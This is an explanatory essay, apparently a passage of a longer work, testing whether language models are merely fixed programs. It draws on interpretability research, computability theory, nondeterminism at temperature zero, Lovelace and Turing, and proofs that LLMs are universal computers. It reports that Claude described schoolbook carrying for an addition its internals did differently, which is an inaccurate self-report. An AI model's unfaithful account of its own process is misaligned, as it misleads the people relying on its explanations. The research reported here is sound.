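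Single neurons in a model like this typically respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. So the researchers trained a replacement model with 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or numbers ending in 6. They traced which features influenced which others on the way to an answer. Since the replacement only approximates Claude, they tested their conclusions on Claude itself. For example, Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

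"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes two parallel paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59. One works with rough sizes and arrives at a sum somewhere near 92. The other uses only the last digits and a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Neither path could produce the answer alone, but together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

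The researchers also asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. That is the method taught in schools, but the features behind the answer followed the same two parallel paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate route. A programmer can make a sorting program log its swaps by putting an instruction next to each one, but Claude has no comparable link between its calculation and its explanation.

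The memorised fact about 6 and 9 also turned up in texts that contain no addition problem. One was a list of academic references citing volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so adding 36 to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. The feature for 6 plus 9 was active just where Claude had to predict that year. When the researchers swapped it for the feature for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Training had produced the kind of reuse that programmers get by writing a routine once and calling it wherever they need it, though nobody had planned for journal references.

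The researchers selected these examples from their successes. They say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the study shows that such mechanisms exist in one model but not how common they are.

### Many narrow rules

Nikankin and colleagues found a less tidy procedure when they looked at individual neurons in their four models. In Llama3-8B, one neuron responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, the two numbers are equal, or the result has a certain remainder. The researchers call this collection of rules of thumb a "bag of heuristics".

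A few such rules can together pick out an answer that none could alone. For 226 − 68, the neuron just described boosts every number from 150 to 180. A rule for results ending in 8 would leave 158, 168 and 178. A rule for results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 4 would rule out 168, and a rule for results below 170 would rule out 178. (Only the first rule comes from the study; the others are made-up rules of the same types.) In the model, each rule adds a little to the scores of the numbers that fit it, and the correct answer usually ends up with the highest total.

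The researchers could assign 91% of the most important neurons to such rules. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy fell by an average of 29%, from about 95%, on the problems the rule applied to, and fell less on other problems. This fits a system in which several rules support each answer. More rules applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, but together they supported the correct answer less strongly.

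Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorisation. They note that they defined the types of rule themselves, so they may have missed patterns that people don't readily recognise. They also note that Llama3-8B treats each number up to 1,000 as a single token, whereas the school method needs separate digits, so models that read one digit at a time might work differently.

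### Whether the rules add up to an algorithm

Queloz and Beckmann dispute the inference that a network using rough rules lacks a sound method, and call it the heuristic exclusion fallacy. In Claude's addition, "somewhere near 92" is a poor answer by itself, but it is enough to determine the sum once another path has supplied the last digit. On this view, the question is whether the rules together give correct answers across the whole range of problems, however crude each rule is.

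*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides new evidence of order among the rules. It studies Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of one of the models that Nikankin and colleagues studied. When asked "what month is six months after August?", the model converts August to 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then turns 14 into February. The researchers had expected it to count round a circle of twelve, because that is how it represents the months. When they copied the relevant activations from the question about August into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14.

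The same 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in their layer, do this work for numbers, months, weekdays and hours. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that layer reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups that work on circles, as in the small network, but with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers. Two of the neurons deal only with whether the sum is odd or even. Nikankin and colleagues would count such a neuron as a rule about remainders, so the two teams may partly be describing the same mechanism in different terms.

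The mechanism is still odd by a programmer's standards. The model answers 82% of the month questions correctly when the interval is at most twelve months, yet it can't do explicit arithmetic modulo 12. On some questions it got wrong, such as which month is twenty months after October, the model often contained the correct sum (30 in this case) but converted it to the wrong month. Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the model makes that conversion, and they don't claim that other models use the same mechanism.

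A third study, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026), found that the rules themselves carry over from one form of problem to another. It gave three Llama-3 models the same calculations as bare sums, word problems and Python code, and found that a small set of neurons served all three. When a model solved a problem in one form but failed in another, copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the additions and subtractions. The copied activations come from layers in which the answer is already present, so the copying may simply have transferred the answer. The result is good evidence that the forms share neurons, but it doesn't explain why those neurons took the wrong values in the failed run.

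### Programs without a single procedure

These findings give some support to the claim that a language model is a program like a sorting program. Parts of a trained network carry out definite steps that researchers can describe, test and sometimes alter with predictable results. The circles and the 28 neurons are evidence against the view that models contain only vague statistical associations.

A language model may have several procedures for the same task, whereas bubble sort has one that runs every time. Queloz and Beckmann report a 2026 experiment in which Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small set of connections that could perform a task by itself. The searches found several sets with little overlap, and no single connection was indispensable. An engineer who finds and monitors one such set could therefore miss the others.

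Procedures can also compete within a model. Queloz and Beckmann discuss work by Rai and colleagues in which language models made mistakes in balancing brackets because unreliable mechanisms outweighed reliable ones. Strengthening the reliable ones raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%, so the models already had a method that worked. By contrast, when Eshuijs and colleagues trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative, it did well partly by relying on which actors the reviews named. Swapping an actor's name often reversed the classification. A test score alone doesn't show whether a model is using a sound method or a shortcut of this kind.

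An ordinary program's source code lists all its procedures, even if it is long and hard to follow, but researchers have to discover a large model's procedures one at a time. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to explain one layer trained on one task. Lindsey and colleagues had better tools, but they say that even their successful case studies capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms in the model.

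## Whether simple, deterministic rules limit what a system can do

Each step of a trained network's arithmetic is simple. The argument's second premise, that simple, deterministic rules can produce only limited behaviour, treats three properties as if they always occurred together. A system is deterministic if the same input and starting state always give the same output. It is predictable if someone can work out what it will do with less effort than running it. It is limited if it cannot do some things, whatever the input.

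A system can be limited without being predictable. A thrown die can only show one of six faces, but nobody can predict which. Determinism, limited ability and predictability may seem to belong together because bubble sort has all three: it is deterministic and limited, and anyone can describe its output in advance.

### Two short rules with long consequences

The Collatz rule applies to whole numbers. If the number is even, halve it. If it is odd, multiply it by 3 and add 1. Repeat until the result is 1. Starting from 26, the rule gives

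26 → 13 → 40 → 20 → 10 → 5 → 16 → 8 → 4 → 2 → 1

which takes 10 steps. Starting from 27 takes 111 steps, and the numbers climb as high as 9,232 on the way. Some starting numbers are easy to predict. For example, 64 takes six steps, because it is 2⁶ and every step halves it. But nobody has a formula that covers all starting numbers. Computers have confirmed that every number up to 10²⁰ and beyond reaches 1, yet there is no accepted proof that all numbers do.

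The Collatz rule is a counterexample to Holloway's claim that people can always fully understand a Turing machine because its parts are straightforward. A child can follow both of the rule's instructions, but knowing them isn't enough to predict what will happen to 27. A defender of the premise could fairly answer that the rule is still limited, since it only turns numbers into other numbers, so testing the claim about limits requires a different example.

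The mathematician John Conway introduced the Game of Life in 1970. It has no players. It runs on a grid of square cells, each live or dead and each with eight neighbours, and all the cells change together at every step:

- A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive.
- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live.
- Every other cell is dead at the next step.

In Conway's Game of Life, a straight row of five live cells settles after six steps into four short bars, which flip between horizontal and vertical for ever. Five live cells arranged in a shape called the R-pentomino take 1,103 steps to settle. By then the pattern has 116 live cells, including six gliders, which are small patterns that travel diagonally across the grid, although no cell moves and the rules contain nothing about travelling.

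With a suitable starting pattern and enough space, the Game of Life can also act as a universal computer, a fixed machine that can run any algorithm given to it as input. The second premise is therefore false as a general statement, because a system with three deterministic rules can do whatever an ordinary computer can. But simple rules don't always lead to rich behaviour. An even simpler rule, that every cell dies at the first step, produces an empty grid. How much a system can do depends on its rules and starting state, which for a language model are its weights and the text in its context window.

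### Questions that no program can answer for every program

Two theorems limit what can be predicted about a program's behaviour. In 1936, Alan Turing proved the first, which says that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Deciding this is called the halting problem. Suppose a checker always gave the right verdict. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of the verdict. If the verdict is "stops", the program runs for ever, and if the verdict is "runs for ever", it stops. The checker is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

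Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, extends this to what programs compute, meaning which outputs they give for which inputs. If some programs have a property of this kind and others lack it, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it has the property. One such property is printing the word "moon". For any program P, we can write a new program that runs P silently, then prints "moon" if P stops. An algorithm that could determine whether any given program prints "moon" would therefore solve the halting problem for P.

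Running time is not a property of this kind, because programs that compute the same thing can take different amounts of time. Wolfram's *P vs. NP and the Difficulty of Computation* presents three small Turing machines that return the same outputs for the same inputs but take different numbers of steps, and none is clearly the fastest. It is easy to decide whether a program stops within 1,000 steps by running it for that many steps.

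These theorems rule out a method that works for all programs, but people can still prove things about particular ones, as they have for bubble sort. The theorems therefore don't show that nobody could ever know what a language model will do. They also assume unlimited memory. A machine with a fixed amount of memory has a finite number of possible states, so it must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state. If it is deterministic, it will then repeat the same cycle forever. A checker could in principle run the machine until it stopped or repeated a state. A language model with frozen weights and a limited context window is such a machine, and operators usually cap the length of its answers, which guarantees that it stops.

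The obstacle for language models is computing time. GPT-2, which is tiny by today's standards, takes in up to 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257. That allows about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ different inputs of full length, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Running the model on one prompt takes seconds, but trying every prompt to find out whether any of them leads to a certain kind of answer would take longer than the age of the universe.

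The post on ADD / XOR / ROL that describes a language model as matrix multiplication applies the same distinction to safety. It is easy to calculate the probability that a model will produce a given text. If "sofa" has a probability of 66.5%, and a full stop after it has a probability of 40%, the probability of both is 26.6%. To promise that a model will produce something undesirable only once in a given number of runs, its developers would have to add up these probabilities over all undesirable texts. Nobody can do this at present, partly because there are too many texts and partly because people can describe "undesirable" only by giving examples.

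Better methods can reduce the computation needed to verify a property, but they cannot make an undecidable problem decidable. The small network for modular addition has few enough possible inputs that researchers could check them all. The proof for bubble sort covers infinitely many lists without testing any of them. Researchers may find similar shortcuts for some properties of large models, and the results of Turing and Rice do not rule this out.

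### A study of unexpected behaviour in sorting programs

*Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis* (Zhang, Goldstein and Levin, 2024), a study from the biologist Michael Levin's group, tests the second premise on bubble sort itself. The paper claims that bubble sort and two related algorithms, insertion sort and selection sort, have abilities that nobody wrote into them. The researchers used sorting as a simplified model of how the cells of an embryo arrange themselves in the right order.

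The researchers made two changes to the algorithms. In ordinary bubble sort, one procedure makes all the swaps. In the altered version, each number follows its own rule, comparing itself with its neighbours and swapping places if they are in the wrong order. The researchers also "froze" some numbers, so that these didn't move when the rule required it. Other numbers could still swap places with some of the frozen ones, while the rest stayed fixed.

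The altered algorithms still sorted the list, and they handled frozen numbers better than the ordinary versions did. The altered bubble sort left an average of 2.64 numbers out of order when the list had three frozen numbers that other numbers could move, and 5.37 when nothing could move the three.

Zhang and colleagues also measured what they call delayed gratification, in which the list becomes less ordered for a while and then more ordered than before. The score compares each rise with the fall before it:

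score = (rise − fall) / fall

For example, if the share of numbers in order falls from 60% to 50% and then rises to 64%, the score is (14 − 10) / 10 = 0.4. The average for the altered bubble sort rose from 0.24 with no frozen numbers to 0.37 with three. The researchers take this as evidence that the algorithm backtracks more when there are obstacles. No part of the program checks whether the list is becoming more ordered, so it is plainer to say that obstacles cause more drops in order, which later swaps reverse. "Delayed gratification" is a vivid name, but it suggests that something in the program is waiting for a reward.

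The researchers also randomly assigned different sorting rules to different numbers in a list and measured how often neighbouring numbers followed the same rule. In mixes of two rules, this share was 0.5 at the start and end, as chance would predict. The most surprising result was that numbers with the same rule clustered in between, although the program had no way to detect which rule a neighbour followed. The researchers also ran a control in which the labels differed but the rules were identical.

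| Rules in the list | Highest clustering | Highest clustering in the control |
|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Bubble and insertion | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Selection and insertion | 0.69 | 0.57 |

The effect is real but modest, since clustering in the control also rose well above 0.5. The researchers tested a likely explanation, which is that the sorting rules differ in speed. A list that used only selection sort needed about 1,100 swaps, while bubble and insertion sort each needed about 2,450 to 2,500. Numbers following the faster rule may therefore reach their places early and stay together until the slower ones catch up. When the researchers allowed repeated values, so that sorting no longer had to break up the clusters, the clusters lasted to the end only in the two mixes that included selection sort. The researchers accept that speed can account for this.

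Critics object that the study isn't about the familiar algorithms. In *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, the forum user vladiim passes on a criticism that Brett Hall made on his podcast. The criticism is that once each number acts on its own, the researchers are studying a system of many interacting agents, and that the Game of Life had already shown that simple local rules produce complex patterns in such systems. Vladiim finds it unsurprising that agents with different strategies separate.

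The criticism is strong against any claim that ordinary bubble sort has hidden abilities, because the ordinary version has no separate agents that could cluster. It is weaker as a claim about what anyone should have expected, since bubble and insertion sort hardly separated more than the control. It also does not support the second premise, because the critics accept as well established that simple rules can have complex results. Zhang and colleagues themselves write that "there is no magic here" and that everything follows from the rules. They add a small, fully visible program with a measurable side effect that nobody wrote into it, though that side effect is a temporary pattern and far from a new ability.

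### When language models are deterministic

Setting a chatbot's temperature to zero makes the software pick the highest-scoring token every time. The same prompt should then always produce the same answer, but in practice it often doesn't.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) measured how much a model's answers vary at temperature zero. The researchers gave a Qwen model with 235 billion weights the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and had it generate 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's birth date, May 11, 1918. They first differed on his birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

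The differences start with rounding. Computers store most fractions and very large numbers only approximately, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. In a language model, such differences are usually too small to matter. But if two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny difference can change which one scores higher. That token then becomes part of the input, so the rest of the text can change too.

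The order changes because a server processes several users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch affects how the software splits up its sums, and that size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. A common explanation is that graphics chips do many calculations at once and the results arrive in varying order, but Thinking Machines Lab found that this is not the cause. When its researchers multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on such a chip, the results were identical every time. Given the same set of requests, the server would return the same answers, but a user sees only one of those requests, so the answers seem to vary at random.

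The researchers rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. The change made the software slower. In a test with a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short texts, the first deterministic version took 55, and an improved version took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers added the method to SGLang, another program for running language models.

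*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics chips can also change the answers of a model that always takes the top token. Models that write out a long chain of reasoning are especially sensitive, because a small early difference can change the reasoning that follows and sometimes the final answer.

Whether a language model is deterministic depends on the setup around it, and engineers can make it deterministic if they accept the drawbacks. Doing so is useful because an engineer who can reproduce a bad answer exactly is more likely to find out what went wrong. But it makes little difference to the second premise. The weights were the same before and after the repair, and the model could write about Feynman either way. The repair also did not let anyone predict, without running the model, what it would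 write.

### Dullien's comparison with a weather simulation

Thomas Dullien, a security researcher also known as Halvar Flake, wrote the post on ADD / XOR / ROL in July 2025. He had called language models mere matrix multiplication in a discussion, and someone objected that "a brain is just some proteins and currents". He wrote the post to explain why his view was less simplistic than it sounded.

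He asks readers to imagine every word as a point in a space with very many dimensions. A text is then a path from point to point. Because the context window is limited, he compares the path to the snake in the video game Snake, which moves forward while the end of its tail disappears. With a fixed random seed, the process is a mathematical function from one sequence of points to another. Developers use examples to steer the process away from paths they don't want.

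Dullien says he gets lost when people ascribe consciousness, ethics or values to such a function. It produces a word each time someone runs it and otherwise does nothing. To him, wondering whether it will "wake up" is like asking a meteorologist whether a weather simulation might. He also thinks such talk is harmful because it makes the technology seem mysterious and magical, much as people once blamed earthquakes on the wrath of gods. He would rather hear developers say they can't ensure that their function generates no harmful sequences, which at least describes a problem someone could work on.

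He does not conclude from this that the second premise is true. He expects the number of problems models can solve to keep growing for a while, and he thinks even today's models could change the world as much as electrification did. The weather simulation is also a poor example of limited or predictable behaviour. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a simulation from a printout and typed in 0.506 where the computer had stored 0.506127. The simulated weather soon looked nothing like the first run, even though the program was small and deterministic.

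The comparison also fails for a language model's output. A simulated storm doesn't make anything wet because it produces only numbers that describe rain. But when a language model writes a computer program or a correct proof, the result is a real program or proof, and whether it works doesn't depend on whether the model is conscious.

The objection about proteins and currents resembles the Effective Altruism Forum commenter's point that physics describes a brain as a mapping between lists of numbers. Dullien answers that people are dramatically different from such a mapping. Hundreds of millions of years of selection shaped them, and their thinking involves enormous numbers of neurons, rich sensory input, hormones and constant monitoring of energy levels. He says that nobody understands this process, and that he couldn't begin to estimate the probability that a person will say a given sequence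 of words.

A commenter in a discussion of ADD / XOR / ROL found this last point too pessimistic. A person is far less likely to say "the the the of of of arpeggio halcyon" than to mention not having slept much lately, and a large collection of texts would allow decent estimates. This weakens the contrast but doesn't remove it, because a model's probabilities can be calculated exactly, while a person's can only be estimated. The larger problem is that Dullien's answer relies on how brains developed, how complex they are and how little people know about them. These may be good reasons to think that a model has no mind, but they are separate from the claim that a model is a function, and each would have to be defended without it.

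### "Just next-token prediction"

A related dispute is over whether language models merely predict the next token. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, & Co*, calls them "kernel-smoother functions". A kernel smoother is a statistical method that estimates an unknown value from known values nearby, giving the nearest ones the most weight, much as an estate agent estimates a flat's rent from the rents of similar flats. DeLong thinks language models are much too simple for words such as "reasoning" and "planning" to be useful.

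He was responding to Scott Cunningham, who had written about research on how Claude composes rhyming verse. In one example, the first line ended in "grab it". Before Claude began the second line, features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" and "habit" were already active, and Claude then wrote a line that led up to the rhyme. Cunningham concluded that Claude doesn't generate text one token at a time.

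Taken literally, that is wrong, because Claude's output does appear one token at a time. But the example shows that the calculation behind a token can involve a word that comes several tokens later. A good predictor of verse would need to do this, since the early words of a line depend on how it will end. "Next-token prediction" accurately describes the form of a model's output and the goal of the first stage of its training. It doesn't describe what happens inside the model, so it doesn't imply a limit on how far ahead the calculation can reach.

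DeLong's description has a similar gap. A smoother needs a measure of which cases are near each other, and calling a network a smoother leaves open how complicated it was to learn that measure. The network for modular addition learned its own, in which two numbers could be close together on one circle and almost opposite on another. Estimating from such an arrangement may be simple, but most of the work went into learning it. DeLong may still be right that "planning" is the wrong word for what Claude does with rhymes, because the word suggests a person thinking ahead.

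In *Why we should anthropomorphize LLMs*, Goedecke replies to Dullien. He agrees that a model maps one sequence of words to another, and he doesn't believe that models have an inner life, though he isn't certain. He accepts the label "next-token predictor" for a base model, which has been through only the first stage of training and may respond to a question with more questions. Assistants such as ChatGPT have been trained further to write as one helpful person would, so he finds words for human personality a convenient way to describe them. For example, saying that OpenAI's model 4o was more obsequious than its model o3 concisely tells users what to expect. He compares this to discussing a character in a television series, which nobody mistakes for a claim that the character exists.

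Human terms can also mislead the researchers who use them. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) examined hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that such terms were common and increasingly so. It accepts that they are often useful but argues that they carry assumptions, such as that a model must reason in natural language or that tests designed for people are the right way to evaluate it. On this evidence, "obsequious" reasonably describes how a model tends to answer but is a poor guide to how it arrives at those answers.

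### What "just a function" rules out

Because a model with frozen weights is a function of its input, nothing outside the calculation, such as a hidden person or a mysterious force, contributes to its answer. The model also keeps no memory of a conversation unless the software puts the text, or some record of it, back into the input. A chatbot doesn't keep thinking about last week's argument between runs, because no calculation is happening then, although software can run the model repeatedly without anyone asking.

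Describing a system as a function doesn't rule out any level of ability. Chess has a finite number of positions, so there is a function that gives a best move for each one. Nobody can compute it in practice, but a program that did would be unbeatable and would still be just a function, as would a program that gave the same answer to every question.

In one sense, a language model that draws its tokens at random can write any text that fits in its context window, because softmax gives every token a probability above zero. A monkey at a typewriter could also produce any text, but which texts a language model is likely to produce depends on its weights and on what is already in the context window. Dullien points out that for any undesirable text that fits in the window, someone could in principle choose the preceding text that makes it most probable. When people connect a model to a shell, the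 program through which a computer takes typed commands, he expects that "literally anything can happen".

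## Whether a fixed program can do what nobody wrote it to do

The argument's third premise, that a fixed program gains no new abilities, is older than electronic computers. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. Punched cards would control its operations. In a passage that *Ada Lovelace* (2012) reprints, she wrote that the engine could not originate anything, but could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

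Lovelace took the machine seriously. She warned that people tend to overrate a new subject at first and then undervalue it when it disappoints them. The longer excerpt in Libarynth's *the analytical engine* also shows that she expected the engine to influence science indirectly, because rearranging formulas to suit it would give people new insight into them.

### Turing's reply to Lovelace

Turing (1950) replied that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer. If any digital machine can learn or think for itself, the engine could have imitated that machine, given the right program, enough storage and enough speed.

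Turing also answered a variant of the objection, that machines never take us by surprise. He wrote that they often surprised him, usually because he had worked out too hastily what to expect. He thought his critics assumed that anyone who learns a fact sees all its consequences at once. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any 16-figure number with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to study its answers and then predict its reply to a new number.

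Surprise is weak evidence about a machine, because it depends on how much the observer has worked out beforehand. The reply about universality is stronger. The engine does only what its cards specify, but with suitable cards it could do anything that any digital machine does.

Mark Halpern, who joined IBM as a programming researcher in 1957, is a modern defender of Lovelace. In *No Ghost in the Machine*, he reads her sentence as claiming both that a computer can do only what we know how to order it to do and that it can do all of it. He accuses Turing of exploiting her omission of the word "only". But Turing's point about universality relies on the claim about "all", so the missing word doesn't affect it.

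The harder case for Halpern is a program that learns to recognise cats from thousands of pictures, without anyone telling it what to look for. He accepts that nobody knows what such a program has picked up, and says it could be a single pixel in one corner. He expects that researchers will eventually find out, and that the program will then look like "just more software". Researchers have since explained some learned procedures, such as that of a small network that adds numbers using rotations around circles. But training produced that procedure before anyone explained it, and nobody had ordered the network to use circles. Lovelace's sentence covers such a case only if ordering a computer to do something includes ordering it to train.

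Halpern mainly wants to deny that computers think. He accepts that a program can do things its programmer never intended, and that a designer may not foresee what a system with many layers of processing will do. His defence of Lovelace therefore doesn't rule out programs behaving in unexpected and dangerous ways.

### How a machine with fixed rules can learn

Turing noticed a puzzle about machines that learn. A machine's rules of operation should describe completely how it will react, whatever has happened to it before. If they do, they never change, and it is hard to see what learning could change. He answered that learning changes lesser rules, "claiming only an ephemeral validity", and suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States, which stays largely the same while Congress passes and repeals laws under it.

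A program that guesses coin tosses can change its behaviour while its instructions stay the same. It stores one number for heads and one for tails, both starting at 0. Its instructions are to guess the side with the higher number, or heads if they are equal, and then add 1 to the number for whichever side comes up. If the coin favours tails, the stored numbers will soon lead the program to guess tails nearly every time.

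"A fixed program" can mean fixed instructions, or fixed instructions together with everything the program has stored. During training, a language model's weights change but the training code is fixed. When people use the model, the weights are fixed too, but the text in the context window changes with every token.

Turing also thought that teaching such a machine through rewards and punishments alone would be slow, because each one conveys little information. He proposed giving it orders in a language as well. If the teacher says "Do your homework now", the machine stores the fact that the teacher said so. It combines this with another stored fact, that everything the teacher says is true, and starts the homework without its builders needing to write any rule about homework.

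### A program that runs other programs

An interpreter, the kind of program to which Karpathy compared language models, is as fixed as a sorting program. Suppose a small interpreter stores whole numbers in labelled boxes and accepts three kinds of instruction: add 1 to a box, subtract 1 from a box, and go to a given line if a box is not zero. A user gives it this program:

1. Add 1 to A.
2. Subtract 1 from B.
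3. If B is not zero, go to line 1.

With 3 in box A and 2 in box B, the first round leaves 4 and 1, the second leaves 5 and 0, and the program stops, having added 3 and 2. If the user writes the first line twice, A goes up by 2 each time B goes down by 1, so a run that starts with 0 in A ends with A holding twice the number that B started with. The interpreter is the same in both cases, and its author wrote neither program. With enough boxes and no limit on the size of the numbers, these three kinds of instruction can express any algorithm, which makes the interpreter a universal computer.

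Bubble sort treats everything in its input as numbers to compare, so no list can make it double a number, while an interpreter treats part of its input as instructions, which can tell it to double one. The third premise is therefore true of bubble sort but not of the interpreter. Since both programs are fixed, being fixed can't be what makes the premise true.

The user still had to write the doubling program, as a defender could point out, but the argument's conclusion is about what the makers built. The comparison with software therefore leaves open whether a language model is more like bubble sort or more like an interpreter.

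### Lag systems and language models

In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) set out to prove that an existing language model is a universal computer. Their proof uses a Lag system, a simple model of computation that Hao Wang introduced in 1963. A Lag system consists of a string of symbols, which serves as its memory, and a list of rules. At each step, the system reads the first few symbols, finds the rule for that combination, adds the rule's output to the end of the string and deletes the first symbol. Autoregressive decoding similarly reads a stretch of text and adds something to the end.

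In the following example, a capital letter marks one position in the string. Each step reads two letters and copies the first to the end. The copy is a capital if the second letter is a capital, and lowercase otherwise.

| Step | Letters read | Added to the end | String afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | a b C d |
| 1 | a b | a | b C d a |
| 2 | b C | B | C d a B |
| 3 | C d | c | d a B c |

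If we treat the string as a ring, so that its first letter comes after its last, the order of the letters is still a, b, c, d. But the mark has moved one place left, from c to b.

A Turing machine has a head that reads and rewrites one symbol on a tape and then moves left or right. Schuurmans and colleagues used the ring as the tape and the mark as the position of the head. Each letter's copy depends on its right-hand neighbour, so information can only travel left, which makes moving the mark right much harder than moving it left. Their solution uses two signals that travel left round the ring at different speeds. The slower signal reaches the place just to the right of the head by going almost all the way round.

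With n symbols in the ring, the Lag system needs 2n steps to imitate one leftward move of the Turing machine. A rightward move normally takes

n(n − 1)² + 3n

steps. For ten symbols, these formulas give 20 and 840.

This method turns one of the smallest known universal Turing machines, which has 15 states and two tape symbols, into a Lag system with 2,027 rules and 262 symbols. Each symbol records what is on the tape at one position, the machine's state if the head is there, and any signal passing through. Every rule reads two symbols. Of the rules, 2,011 add one symbol to the end of the string and 16 add two. Those 16 make the string longer, which gives the machine more tape when it needs it.

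They then used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to apply the rules. They represented each symbol by a pair of tokens and wrote a single system prompt, a text that precedes every input, which consisted of copies of the full rule table. Each step of the computation works as follows:

1. Software places the system prompt before the next two symbols of the string.
2. The model writes one or two symbols and then a token that means "stop", always taking the highest-scoring token.
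3. Software adds the new symbols to the end of the string and moves forward by one symbol.

Schuurmans and colleagues tested all 2,027 pairs, and Gemini gave the correct output for every one. Every step of every computation uses one of these pairs, so testing them all covers computations of any length. The program goes into the starting string, while the system prompt and weights stay the same. The researchers concluded that Gemini was already a general-purpose computer. Their conclusion relies on the Church–Turing thesis, the widely accepted claim that a Turing machine can carry out any step-by-step procedure.

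The same study proves that a much simpler model can also be universal. Long before neural language models, engineers predicted text from tables of short word sequences. A table of four-word sequences, read with the same loop, can imitate any Turing machine. Each rule fits into the table because it takes in two symbols and puts out at most two. But if the table may add only one symbol per step, it isn't universal, even with longer sequences, because the string never grows.

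Being universal therefore doesn't set Gemini apart from a lookup table. But Gemini took its rules from its prompt, with no change to its weights, whereas someone has to enter the rules into the table itself.

### Networks that nobody has trained

Two years later, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, repeated the proof with a smaller Lag system of 1,857 rules and 249 symbols. They had first used a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that is no longer in service, so outsiders can't check that result. They therefore switched to a version of Llama 4, whose weights Meta has published. An automated search for a suitable system prompt combined a description of the task in ordinary language with feedback about the rules the model had got wrong so far. With the final prompt, Llama 4 applied all 1,857 rules correctly.

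The study's more surprising results come from networks with random weights. Such a network can't follow a prompt in English, so the researchers trained two others. An encoder gives each of the Lag system's symbols a code, which is a list of numbers, and a decoder turns codes back into symbols. Training adjusted the encoder and decoder until the random network, given the codes of two symbols, produced the code of the right answer. The random network's weights never changed.

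The researchers tried this with three kinds of network, including one that uses attention, the mechanism in transformers. They started each kind from 30 sets of random weights. Small networks sometimes failed, but once the lists held 64 numbers, every run produced a code that worked for all 1,857 rules. Some runs succeeded after about 1,000 rounds of training.

From this, Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training adds programmability, which they define as the ease of finding a suitable prompt, and that a language model's computational power doesn't come from training. People can give a trained model instructions in ordinary language, but an untrained network needs a specially constructed code. On this view, further training on instructions and training to write out a chain of thought also make models easier to program.

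The earlier study ended with a bolder conjecture, which it called extreme. It suggested that almost every language model with random weights is a universal computer, and that training on human text merely makes the model's behaviour understandable to people. The experiments with random networks support this conjecture to the extent that the learned codes can be treated as mere translation.

### Memory, exact answers and the modified loop

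Strict universality requires unlimited memory, and a language model with frozen weights and a limited context window is a finite machine. In these proofs, the string is stored outside the window and can keep growing, so the limit is the available storage. Real computers have the same limit, and people still call a laptop a universal computer.

The modified loop is a more serious condition. A chatbot normally reads the most recent text and drops the oldest when its context window is full. In the proofs, the model reads from the front of the string while its output goes to the back, so it eventually reads everything. Schuurmans and colleagues acknowledge that this "might seem peculiar", because the model was trained to predict the token that comes directly after the ones it has read.

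They nevertheless call the model "unaided", because the software around it only moves text. Like a laptop's processor, Gemini carries out a small set of fixed operations and depends on separate memory, and neither is universal alone. A sceptic who says that Gemini just looks up entries in a table while the loop supplies everything else could therefore make a similar objection to the processor. The proofs show that a language model can serve as the processor of a universal computer, not that a chatbot in its usual setup is one.

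The model also has to give the same answer whenever it is given the same pair, so the researchers always took the top-scoring token and fixed the random seeds. This is hard to guarantee. Thinking Machines Lab found that a server's answers can vary even at temperature zero.

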